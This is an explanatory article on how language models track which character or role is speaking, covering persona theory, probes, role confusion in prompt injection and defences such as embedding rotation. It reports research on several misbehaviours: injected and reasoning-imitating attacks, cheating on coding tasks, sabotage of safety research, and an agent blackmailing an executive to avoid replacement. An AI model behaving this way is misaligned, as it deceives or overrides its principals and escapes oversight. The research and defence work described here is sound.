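# How language models track which character is speaking and what makes them switch

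## What does it mean for a language model to speak as a character?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. The model receives the conversation as a single document in which several parties speak, and it writes the next words for one of them. By default that party is a polite, knowledgeable AI helper, which researchers call the Assistant, but the same model can also write as Shakespeare, the villain of a story or the person asking the questions. Researchers study how a model tracks who is speaking at each point in the document and what makes it switch from the Assistant to another character. This matters for safety because developers aim most of their training in honesty and caution at the Assistant, and another character may not share those traits.

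### From predicted text to a chat

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.25 and spread the rest over "floor", "chair" and thousands of others. During training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average penalty over an enormous collection of text. Software then generates text by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again.

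Researchers call a model with only this training a base model. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model has no default personality and mimics the author of whatever text it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model needs some account of what Linda believes and what David wants, as well as a sense of which words go together. A character of this kind, with its traits and voice, is called a persona.

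A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. A developer formats the input as a dialogue between a "Human" and an "Assistant", puts the request in the Human's part and lets the model write the Assistant's. One prompt from 2021 opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. Developers now add a second stage, post-training, in which they use many such dialogues to adjust the model's parameters, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

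Current chat systems divide the dialogue with role tags, special tokens that mark where each party's text begins and ends. A role is the labelled channel in which a piece of text arrives. The system role carries the developer's instructions, the user role the person's messages, and the assistant role the replies. Many systems add roles for tool output, such as web search results, and for the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

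The blog essay *roleplaying by llm* (2024) contains a short prompt, which the model receives as a single sequence of tokens with markers that open and close each turn. The system turn reads "Play the part of William Shakespeare. Do not break character.", and the user's turn reads "How is it going?" The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. It might write "Passing well, good friend, though the playhouse roof doth leak", followed by a closing marker, at which point the software stops and waits for the user.

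A language model keeps no memory between replies. When the user writes again, the software sends the whole transcript as input, including the model's own earlier replies. The tags that mark each role are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and a standard model has no separate input channel for each role. It has to learn what the tags mean from training, and this learning can fail. In role confusion, for example, a model internally treats text as coming from a role other than the one its tags state.

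### Role, persona and authorship

Every line in this transcript has a role, a persona speaking in it, and an author, which may or may not be the model. People often confuse the three because in an ordinary chat, the model writes the text in the assistant role, in the Assistant's voice.

The leaking roof example is already an exception, because the model wrote the line in the assistant role but in Shakespeare's voice. Suppose instead that a developer had typed the line into the assistant's turn before the model ran. Many programming interfaces allow this, and researchers use it to see how a model continues from text it did not generate. The role and persona would be the same, but the author would be the developer. If the user instead copies the model's line into the next message and asks what it means, the words are in the user role, although the model wrote them and the voice is still Shakespeare's.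 If the user asks for a scene between Hamlet and Ophelia, a single assistant turn will contain two personas, and possibly a narrator as a third.

A language model can write text in the assistant role without speaking as a character. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, the model answered with many lines of Python code. Programmers use that expression as a placeholder for text that a program will fill in later. Marks and colleagues think the model most likely processed the whole chat as an excerpt from a computer program and continued it.

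These distinctions determine what an experiment can establish. A model might detect that an assistant turn has begun without having a usable record of which character is speaking. Another might track characters well but be unable to tell its own earlier sentences from ones a developer inserted.

### Models as simulators

In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that models like GPT fit none of the few imagined designs that AI safety writers had mostly debated before ChatGPT: agents that pursue a goal without further instruction, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* recounts. In the vocabulary that grew out of the essay, the model is a simulator and the characters in its text are simulacra. The simulator relates to its simulacra as the rules of a physics simulation relate to the objects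 moving in it. A simulacrum may have goals, and the simulator can produce another with the opposite goals if the text requires one.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the idea more precise with the game of twenty questions. A human answering the questions picks an object and sticks to it. A chat model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. Each answer rules out some objects, and the final reveal names one of those left. If the model generates the reveal again, it may name a different object that is equally consistent with the game so far. On this account, a model likewise maintains a range of possible characters, which the text narrows, and never commits to a single one.

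One can write the claim as a weighted average. The probability of the next token is the sum, over all characters, of the probability that this character is speaking, given the text so far, times the probability that this character would produce that token:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(next token | character, text)

A system prompt about Shakespeare shifts most of the model's probability to Shakespeare as the speaker. A modern slang word in the middle of his speech would shift some of that probability to other speakers, perhaps an actor or a student writing a parody.

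The formula describes a model's output, and Shanahan and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to imply that a model explicitly represents simulacra inside it. A model could behave as if it weighed up characters without computing anything that corresponds to the weights, so the simulator view alone does not specify the mechanism.

### The persona selection model

According to a January 2023 summary quoted in course slides by Lambert, a model punished in post-training for simulating bad characters ends up as one that "only ever simulates one character", the helpful, honest and harmless Assistant. In 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed a more careful version, the persona selection model, though they claim no originality for the basic picture. In their model, a base model has learned a distribution over personas, including many guesses about what an "Assistant" would be like. Each post-training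 example serves as evidence, raising the weight of the Assistants who would have given that reply and lowering the weight of those who would not. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can still shift which Assistant appears.

The theory's best-known application is to emergent misalignment. After further training on insecure code written in response to ordinary programming requests, models began saying in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the persona selection model explains this.

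| Possible Assistant | Weight before | Chance of inserting a flaw unasked | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and helpful | 90% | 1% | 22.5% |
| Careless | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| Malicious | 2% | 75% | 37.5% |

Each final weight is the starting weight times the chance in the third column, divided by the total of those products. One bad example raises the malicious Assistant's weight from 2% to 37.5%, and a malicious Assistant would behave badly in far more than code. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three Assistants would have been about equally likely to write it, and the weights would barely have changed. Experiments support this. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion statement, describes a Claude model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then sabotaged safety research. The wider misbehaviour went away once the training prompts explicitly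 asked for the cheating.

A weakness of the reasoning in the table is that its prediction depends on the starting weights. With a smaller weight for malice or a larger one for carelessness, it predicts a sloppy model that doesn't talk about world domination. Readers of the essay therefore objected that it explains results after the fact and could have explained the opposite results too. Its defenders answer that the code had blatant security holes that few honest programmers would add unprompted, and that the theory needs only a rise in malice over the original model. That is a fair reply for this experiment. The effect of the explicit request is stronger evidence for the theory, because the code stays much the same and only what it implies about the writer changes. Successful predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence than either.

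Marks and colleagues allow that post-training may teach a model new things, that the Assistant may vary across contexts and that a model may sometimes break character. They leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour. One extreme view is that the model itself has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. This view is popularly symbolised by the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system with no aims of its own, and any aims belong to the characters it runs.

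A possibility between these two is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as a character who knows the results and lies. Or it might usually write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, checking whether each character is honest would miss the deception, because it comes from the switch: Bob sincerely denies knowing the results, and Alice is never asked about them.

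The existing evidence counts against both extremes. Without the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a data file and continued the file. A base model behaves this way, but an agent with stable aims of its own would hardly do so. Marks and colleagues found evidence against the opposite view, that the model is a purely neutral engine. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to favour if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, then let the model finish the user's sentence. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the trained model kept leaning towards the preferred task, while its base model stayed near even odds. In a purely neutral engine, the Assistant's preferences would not affect the user's words, although one character's traits may simply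 have carried over into the writing of another. Anthropic also doubts that the theory will hold indefinitely, since post-training grew substantially in 2025 and longer post-training may produce systems that are less like any persona in the original text.

### An underspecified character

Another criticism is that the Assistant is a character, but a poorly defined one. In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that developers began with a very thin sketch of a helpful and harmless AI that answers questions. A novelist given only that sketch would have to invent nearly everything else. nostalgebraist attributed the most noticeable traits of today's assistants either to developers' early choices, some of them thoughtless, or to the models' own attempts to fill in what nobody had specified. Models fill these gaps partly from what people have written about chatbots, including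 fiction about dangerous machines. The sketch is also circular in places. If the character describes itself as a text predictor, the text it should predict depends on what such a character would say, which is what still needs to be specified.

Anthropic acknowledged in *assistant axis* that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is, because its personality draws on countless associations in the training data that they do not directly control.

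People disagree about how much the gaps matter. One commenter on *the void* argued that post-training overwhelms whatever the base model learned from stories about bad AI, because such stories might shift the odds between a good persona and a bad one by a couple of bits (a factor of about four), while post-training applies pressure many orders of magnitude greater. Another commenter pointed out that this pressure acts on what the model writes during training, so it can't separate characters that would write the same things there, even if one of them is deceptive. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how often those characters would behave differently in use. The second commenter also allowed that Anthropic's method of training against a long written description of Claude may leave fewer gaps than most.

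The persona selection model can accommodate much of the criticism because it already describes the Assistant as a spread of possible characters. An underspecified Assistant has a wide spread, so a conversation should more easily shift the language model towards another character. Experiments can measure how easily this happens.

### Reading and changing activations

Researchers examine a model's activations to find out whether it holds a record of who is speaking, because behaviour alone cannot show this. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes an activation vector for each token, typically made up of several thousand numbers. The vector for "roof" in Shakespeare's reply might carry information about the word's meaning, its place in the sentence and the speaker, though no single number in the vector has to correspond to any of these.

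A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build one for role, a researcher collects activation vectors from tokens in user turns and assistant turns, then fits weights and a constant that separate the two groups. The probe multiplies each number in a new vector by its weight, adds the products and the constant, and converts the sum into a probability. For example, with a toy vector of (2, −1), weights of (1.5, 0.5) and a constant of −1, the sum is 1.5 and the probability of "assistant" is 0.82. If the probe does well on text it was not trained on, the activations contain information that distinguishes the roles.

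A probe that correctly predicts the role does not show that the model uses that information. The probe may also be detecting something else. If every user turn in the data is a short question and every assistant turn is a polite paragraph, a probe that detects style will appear to detect role. Placing identical sentences in both roles removes this confound.

Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. To get a pirate direction, v, a researcher takes the model's average activation while it writes as a pirate and subtracts its average activation while it answers plainly. Then, while the model answers a question about tax, the researcher replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the tax advice starts to sound like a pirate's, the direction affects behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) derived such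 directions for many characters and found a main one that concerns how close a model is to its default Assistant. Steering doesn't show whether the model relies on a direction when nobody intervenes, and a large α can make the text incoherent. Removing the direction and seeing what the model can no longer do is a better test of whether the model normally uses it.

Probes and steering both require a researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned stock:

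h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction and each f is a number measuring how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the network for using many directions at once, so nearly every f is zero for any given token. Researchers call these directions features and name them by reading the passages where each is strongest. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one feature is active when the model faces an ethical dilemma and also in stories whose characters face one, so researchers labelled it "inner conflict". Such a label is an interpretation of examples, but it gains support if steering with the feature produces the behaviour one would expect from the label, as it did for features for secrecy and sarcasm in the same model.

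Marks and colleagues base part of their case on findings from sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, and in one study fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. This fits the view that post-training selects among characters the model could already write. But features inherited from ordinary text may also be the easiest for people to recognise and name. If so, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, the method would make the Assistant look more like the other characters than it is.

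## How does a model tell whose turn a piece of text belongs to?

Developers use role tags to mark authority as well as speakers. In most chat systems, the system role outranks the user role, and tool output counts only as information. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Suppose a user asks, in English, for a summary of a web page, and the page contains the sentence "Reply only in French." The model should treat that sentence as part of the page and answer in English. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in material like this, hoping the model will obey it.

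A model can resist a command hidden in tool output in two ways. It can register that the command is in tool output, which has no authority to give orders, or it can recognise wording that was typical of attacks in its training. Recognition fails when an attacker finds new wording, so the first way would be much safer, but it requires the model to keep track of the role of each piece of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for a record of these roles in models' activations.

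### Separating tags from style

In ordinary chats, tags and style almost always agree, so a role probe trained on them might detect only style. Ye and colleagues avoided this by training on web text that contains no conversation. They put a copy of each passage inside the tags for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. A line advertising a barbecue class for beginners, for example, appears word for word in all five roles, so a consistent difference between the activations for "barbecue" can only come from the tags. For each model they used 250 passages, giving 1,250 tagged sequences and about 1.28 million tokens. They left out the activations of the tags and added random filler where a model's chat format would otherwise have placed one role later in the sequence than another.

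At each layer, the probe computes one number per role from a token's activation vector h, using weights w and a constant b for that role, and converts the numbers into probabilities:

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. If the numbers for user, tool and reasoning were 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. Ye and colleagues call these probabilities Userness, Toolness and so on, or more plainly, the user score and the tool score. They accepted a probe only if it worked on web passages it had not seen and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations.

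### When style and tags disagree

In the first test, Ye and colleagues ran a conversation about growing tomatoes through gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model with 20 billion parameters and public weights. They ran the same text with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives each kind of text's average score for its original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
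|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe had learned only the difference that tags make, so it should have had nothing to detect once they were removed. Yet the scores in the middle column barely changed. Ye and colleagues conclude that a reasoning-like style shifts the activations in the same direction as reasoning tags do. In the last column, the tags conflict with the style. They marked every token as the user's, but the reasoning text had an average user score of only 2%, and the assistant's text had 1%.

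After testing one conversation, Ye and colleagues repeated the test with four models and 200 conversations. They took the user messages from two public collections and had each model write its own replies. Then they put whole conversations inside tool tags, which resembles an agent reading a web page that contains a user-like command. The user's text still had a user score of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and a tool score below 20%. Text in the assistant's style kept an assistant score of 85% to 98%.

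Moving the user's text from user tags to tool tags lowered its user score by 12 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and by 3 in the larger gpt-oss-120b, with the other two models in between. But if tags alone determined the score, it would have fallen to about zero.

### From role scores to behaviour

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion, as measured by a probe, predicts which attacks succeed. In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b worked as an agent that had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied and sometimes attributed it to a particular speaker. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent followed the command 2% of the time in the band where the probe's user scores were lowest and 70% of the time in the band where they were highest.

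Stating plainly who was speaking worked as a role cue. Of the 212 versions that Ye and colleagues wrote, 24% attributed the command to the user, but these made up all of the top 5% by user score. The user score also predicted an attack's success after controlling for the role each version claimed. Its regression coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. That would raise a 20% chance of success to 31%.

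Another attack used text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues rewrote that text in an ordinary style while keeping its argument, average success across the models they tested fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning score of the inserted text fell from 79% to 29%. The imitation had scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%. Absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest band of reasoning scores to 90% in the highest.

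These attacks date from late 2025. By June 2026, according to a companion write-up by Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models mostly resisted attacks that imitated their reasoning, apparently by discounting text that did not resemble it. Ye and colleagues warn that a model that discounts its own reasoning may stop acting on it, and people who read the reasoning would then learn less about why the model did something.

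Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. The same write-up describes Claude models that, in the assistant role, wrote text resembling a user's command and later treated it as a real instruction. An agent that needs a person's permission to delete files or spend money could approve its own request this way.

### Position as a cue

A system prompt normally comes first, so a model can learn to associate the beginning of the input with the system role. To separate the effect of position from that of tags, Ye and colleagues removed all the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at the hundredth token. In gpt-oss-20b, the untagged text at the beginning had a system score close to 100%, while the real system prompt had a score of about 5%. Even when the system prompt was in its usual place, its score dropped quickly from one token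 to the next. This may help explain why models follow long system prompts less reliably. However, Ye and colleagues ran the position test on only one model, and developers train the system role differently.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar dependence in behaviour. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to treat the system message as a task and the user message as material for it. For example, the system message might ask the model to classify the answer to a question as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user might write "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question. The training data contained no attacks but the test data did, so the models could not pass by memorising what attacks look like.

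Wang and colleagues found that models whose training appeared to have worked had learned to follow whichever text resembled the kinds of task in that training, regardless of its role. When the contents of the system and user messages were swapped, the replies hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this. In Llama, resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 33% to 96%.

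The retrained model had another shortcut. It seemed to give special authority to the first few tokens and to treat the rest of the system message much like the user's text. When Wang and colleagues put a few harmless general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message, correct behaviour on a diagnostic task fell from 100% to below 50%. The extra sentences did much less damage when they came after the main instruction. Correct behaviour also declined when Wang and colleagues increased only the main instruction's distance from the start, either by inserting blank tokens or by altering the numbers that encode each token's position.

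Training specifically for security can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples built to teach the instruction hierarchy, then tested it with system prompts that told it to refuse certain requests. They added a sentence cancelling the refusal rule to either the user message, which has no authority to cancel it, or the system message, which does. With the sentence in the user message, the model refused 100% of the time before fine-tuning and 99.8% after. With the sentence in the system message, refusals rose from 74% to 99.2%. The training had made the model respond to the suspicious sentence almost regardless of its role, which supports the worry about memorised attacks, though the test set had only 50 examples.

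### Following the wrong instruction

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often finished chat models follow the system message when the user contradicts it. In a typical prompt, the system message asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. A program can easily check whether a response follows these instructions. When there was no conflict, each of the six models followed the instructions 75% to 91% of the time. When there was a conflict, they followed only the system message in 10% to 46% of cases on average.

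The models often followed their default tendencies. When nothing in the prompt indicated which instruction had priority, all six tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals and to write at least ten sentences rather than fewer than five, though they differed sharply on word count. Explicitly telling them to always follow the system's instruction helped some of them, but even then the best result was 64%, for GPT-4o on simple prompts. The models date from 2024 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the rates do not describe current systems.

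When a model follows the user's instruction over a conflicting one from the system, it may have failed to register which instruction came from the system, or it may have registered this and given the system's instruction too little weight. Ye and colleagues looked for evidence of the first explanation using 160 prompts from the study by Geng and colleagues. They used the ratio of system score to user score to predict when gpt-oss-20b would follow the user's instruction instead of the system's. The prediction reached an AUC of 0.74, which means that a randomly chosen case where the user's instruction prevailed had a 74% chance of receiving a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and prompt length alone gave 0.59. Role confusion therefore seems to account for some of these failures, but an AUC of 0.74 is low enough that other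 causes could account for many of them.

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) found signs of the second explanation in Llama 3.1 8B. Zeng measured how much each of two conflicting instructions raised or lowered the model's score for the first token of its reply. The system's and user's instructions pushed the score in opposite directions in 26% of cases, compared with 16% when the prompt attributed one instruction to a majority of people and the other to a minority. Yet the model usually followed the majority's instruction and rarely followed the system's. Its computation reflected the conflict between system and user, but it did not resolve that conflict by rank. The opposing effects don't prove that the model represented which instruction came from the system, since two instructions can compete without any record of their source.

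### Can the model still tell the roles apart?

Ye and colleagues argue that style affects role scores and, more strongly, that text that sounds like a role is indistinguishable inside the model from text that really has that role. Their probes do not establish the stronger claim, because a probe reads only a few directions in an activation vector with thousands of dimensions. Style may dominate those directions while others still record the tag. One could test this by training a new probe on text in which every style appears inside every kind of tag. If that probe identified the tags accurately, the model would have the information it needs, and the failure would lie in how the model uses that information.

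The form of the probe adds to the difficulty because its probabilities for the roles must add up to 100%, so it cannot give the same token a high score for both user and tool. But when a tool returns a chat transcript, the whole transcript is tool output, even though a user wrote one of its lines. A high user score for that line could partly reflect a correct reading of who is speaking inside the quotation. The link to successful attacks is therefore better evidence of confusion than the scores alone, because a model that obeys the quoted line has clearly given it the wrong authority.

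Whether role confusion causes the obedience is also in dispute. Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, reproduced the main effects in gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and then tried to change the model's role representation directly. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the reasoning score but hardly affected whether attacks succeeded. Steering along a direction built to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to show whether the reasoning direction plays a causal role.

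Mogford then replaced the activations for the reasoning-like text with those for the plain rewrite. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size had the same effect. Two other findings made Mogford doubt the causal account. About 95% of the difference between the two sets of activations lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the reasoning score no longer predicted success when Mogford compared only texts of the same style. The rise from 9% to 90% may therefore come mostly from mixing two groups of texts that differ in many ways.

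Ye replied in comments under the name charlescye and agreed that the probe's directions measure role confusion rather than cause it. Ye also conceded that the experiment with rewritten reasoning is hard to interpret, and based the causal argument on the experiment in which the hidden command stayed the same and only the surrounding text varied. The researchers measured the user score before the model replied, so obedience could not have caused the score. A third factor that explained both the score and the obedience would have to respond to real user tags, respond to false statements about the speaker, and make the model more likely to comply. Ye argues that such a factor would be the user role or a component of it.

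This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a broad idea of what a role is. Some of the surrounding texts may have made the command look more like an instruction addressed to the model. Real user tags would do this too, since users mostly give instructions. If looking like an instruction to the model counts as part of the user role, the causal claim stands, but it no longer means that the model mistook one speaker for another.

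The four models in the cross-model test had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. According to the write-up, every model tested separated user from assistant text well, but few separated reasoning as cleanly as gpt-oss-20b, the model used in the main case study. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, have since adapted the probes to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran 2,000 injections on each model and measured how well the system score of the outside text distinguished them from 1,000 harmless prompts. The AUC was 0.82 in Qwen and 0.80 in Gemma for injections that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for those that failed.

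The link between role scores and success therefore extends to other models, but success was more strongly linked to how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task. That measure reached 0.95 and 0.89 for successful injections. Gupta and Tembey suggest that it does better because it is closer to the process that forms the reply. They also cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which a probe detected that the smaller Qwen3-8B had been exposed to an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly identified the risk but still took an action that did nothing to avoid it, so better perception would not have been enough.

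### Training the hierarchy and marking every token

The most direct remedy is to train models on conflicts between roles. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) traces the idea to Wallace and colleagues, who formalised a priority order for sources of instructions. The paper counts prompt injection as one of the failures to follow that order. Developers now have datasets for this training, such as *IH-Challenge* (2026), and many variants of the method. Describing the priority order in the prompt helps little, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) concludes from the literature that models are unlikely to follow it robustly without extra training.

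Training data can easily introduce new shortcuts. If tool output appears only in examples of attacks, a model may learn to distrust all tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) guards against this by adding harmless tool text to 70% of the preference-training examples in which tool text is not the source of the conflict. Wang and colleagues would expect further shortcuts to appear after each repair, as happened in their own experiments. They attribute this to a weak signal, since only a few tags at the edges of a message reliably distinguish a system token from a user token hundreds of words later.

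Wang and colleagues therefore tried to strengthen the signal throughout the message. A model receives a position number with every token, and they left a large gap in the numbering between the two roles. If the system message ends at position 8 and the gap is 512, the next token gets position 521 instead of 9. After fine-tuning with the gap, Llama's resistance to one set of extraction attacks rose from 33% to 62%, and Gemma's from 70% to 92%. Performance on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. But Llama's resistance to attempts to take over its task rose only from 33% to 37%, and on another set of attacks it fell from 90% to 85%. When they trained the embeddings of the tags instead, Llama's resistance to extraction reached only 35%. *LTBD* (2026) returns to marking the boundaries. It freezes the model and learns only four tokens, which mark the start and end of trusted and untrusted text.

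Other researchers put the role into the token's embedding, the vector that represents a token when it enters the model. In a standard model, "delete" has the same embedding in a system prompt and on a web page, and the model has to work out its role from context. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector for the role to every token:

input vector = embedding of the token + vector for its role

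It uses four such vectors, for system, user, data and output. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the method with a second learned vector for each role, meant to let the role's effect vary from token to token.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data instead of adding to them, and leaves those of instructions unchanged. The software takes the numbers in each data embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The rotated vector has the same length as the original but is at right angles to it, so the model can distinguish the two versions of a word from the first layer onwards. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, though the model needs fine-tuning to learn what it means.

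Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. They then tested the models by inserting an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. Rotation raised this separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models using special boundary tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data. The models' general usefulness changed little.

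Rotation also made indirect prompt injections less successful. Averaged across the models, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder benchmark. For less familiar kinds of attack in that benchmark, it fell only from 45% to 36%. Adding a learned role vector, as in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave almost no improvement over boundary tokens in the same tests. Zverev and colleagues found that this vector separated instructions from data less well in the deeper layers. None of the models had seen attacks in training, so memorised wording is unlikely to explain the gains from rotation.

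The method works only if software can identify in advance which text is data. An email program can mark every message it retrieves, but in an open-ended chat a single user message may contain both a request and a pasted document. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model can prevent prompt injection perfectly if it processes instructions and data in a shared space without enforced separation. The proof does not establish how low the attacks' success rate can go.

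A clear mark on every token also helps only if the model learns to rely on it. Ye, again commenting as charlescye, expects this to be the hard part of role embeddings. He suspects that models learn much of their role behaviour in pretraining, in line with the persona selection model, and that the cues they learn there will be difficult to override with later training.

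## How does a model keep two or more speakers apart?

Role tags cannot separate characters who share a turn. In a scene between Hamlet and Ophelia, for example, the model has to keep his anger apart from her grief. Even in an ordinary chat, it has to use what the user feels and knows without attributing it to the Assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied part of this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by looking for directions in the model's activations that correspond to emotions.

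Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". To get a vector for anger, they averaged the activations over the angry stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The vector represents the concept of anger, but they stress that it does not imply that the model feels anything.

### Whose emotion, on whose turn

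We can't tell whose anger a vector made from stories represents, so Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI. They gave each party an emotion at random, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. If angry people always talked to calm AIs instead, nobody could tell a vector for the person's anger from one for the AI's calm.

They then sorted the activations by whose emotion they concerned and whose turn it was, which gave four vectors for every emotion. Suppose Bob is angry because a colleague got the promotion he wanted, and Carla stays calm while she talks to him. The table shows how the study found the model represents their emotions.

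| | Bob's anger | Carla's calm |
|---|---|---|
| On Bob's turn | Present speaker: angry | Other speaker: calm |
| On Carla's turn | Other speaker: angry | Present speaker: calm |

The direction for Bob's anger depends on whether Bob is speaking. If the model had a separate set of directions for each character, that direction would be the same on both turns. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vector for the present speaker's anger was very similar whether the human or the AI was speaking, and so was the vector for the other speaker's anger. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles.

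This arrangement allows a single activation to carry both parties' emotions without mixing them up. If Carla became angry too, part of an activation on her turn might be

h ≈ 3p + 2o

where p and o are the present-speaker and other-speaker directions for anger, each of length 1. Multiplying h by p gives 3 + 2(p · o), which is about 3 because p · o is close to zero. A later layer could therefore read Carla's anger without picking up Bob's.

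The same pattern appeared when Sofroniew and colleagues replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names ("Person 1" and "Person 2"), and when they framed the dialogue as a story told by the Assistant. They found no significant set of emotion vectors specific to either speaker, although other properties of the Assistant may have dedicated features.

These shared vectors still affect what the Assistant does. In one test, an early version of the model acted as a company's AI agent and learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail 22% of the time. The vectors made from the stories resemble the present-speaker vectors, and steering the model with the story vector for "desperate" raised the blackmail rate to 72%.

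The other-speaker vectors seem to encode more than the other party's emotion. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the reply to "Hi, Claude.", the model apologised under the vector for an angry other speaker and offered reassurance under the vector for a frightened one. The angry other-speaker vector also partly resembled the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" and "guilty", with cosine similarities of 0.36 and 0.34. So the model may represent Bob's anger partly through the response it calls for from Carla. Some of this overlap could come from the synthetic dialogues, if the model that wrote them was better at portraying an angry person with an apologetic AI than at portraying less expected pairs. Steering also made some of the other replies incoherent.

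### The hand-over between turns

When the turn changes, the present speaker becomes the other speaker. In the format Sofroniew and colleagues used, "Assistant:" comes just before the reply, so the colon is the last token the model reads before it starts writing. They tested this change of speaker with eight messages whose emotional tone differed from that of a likely reply. In one, a user announced that they had put their entire retirement savings into a cryptocurrency a coworker recommended.

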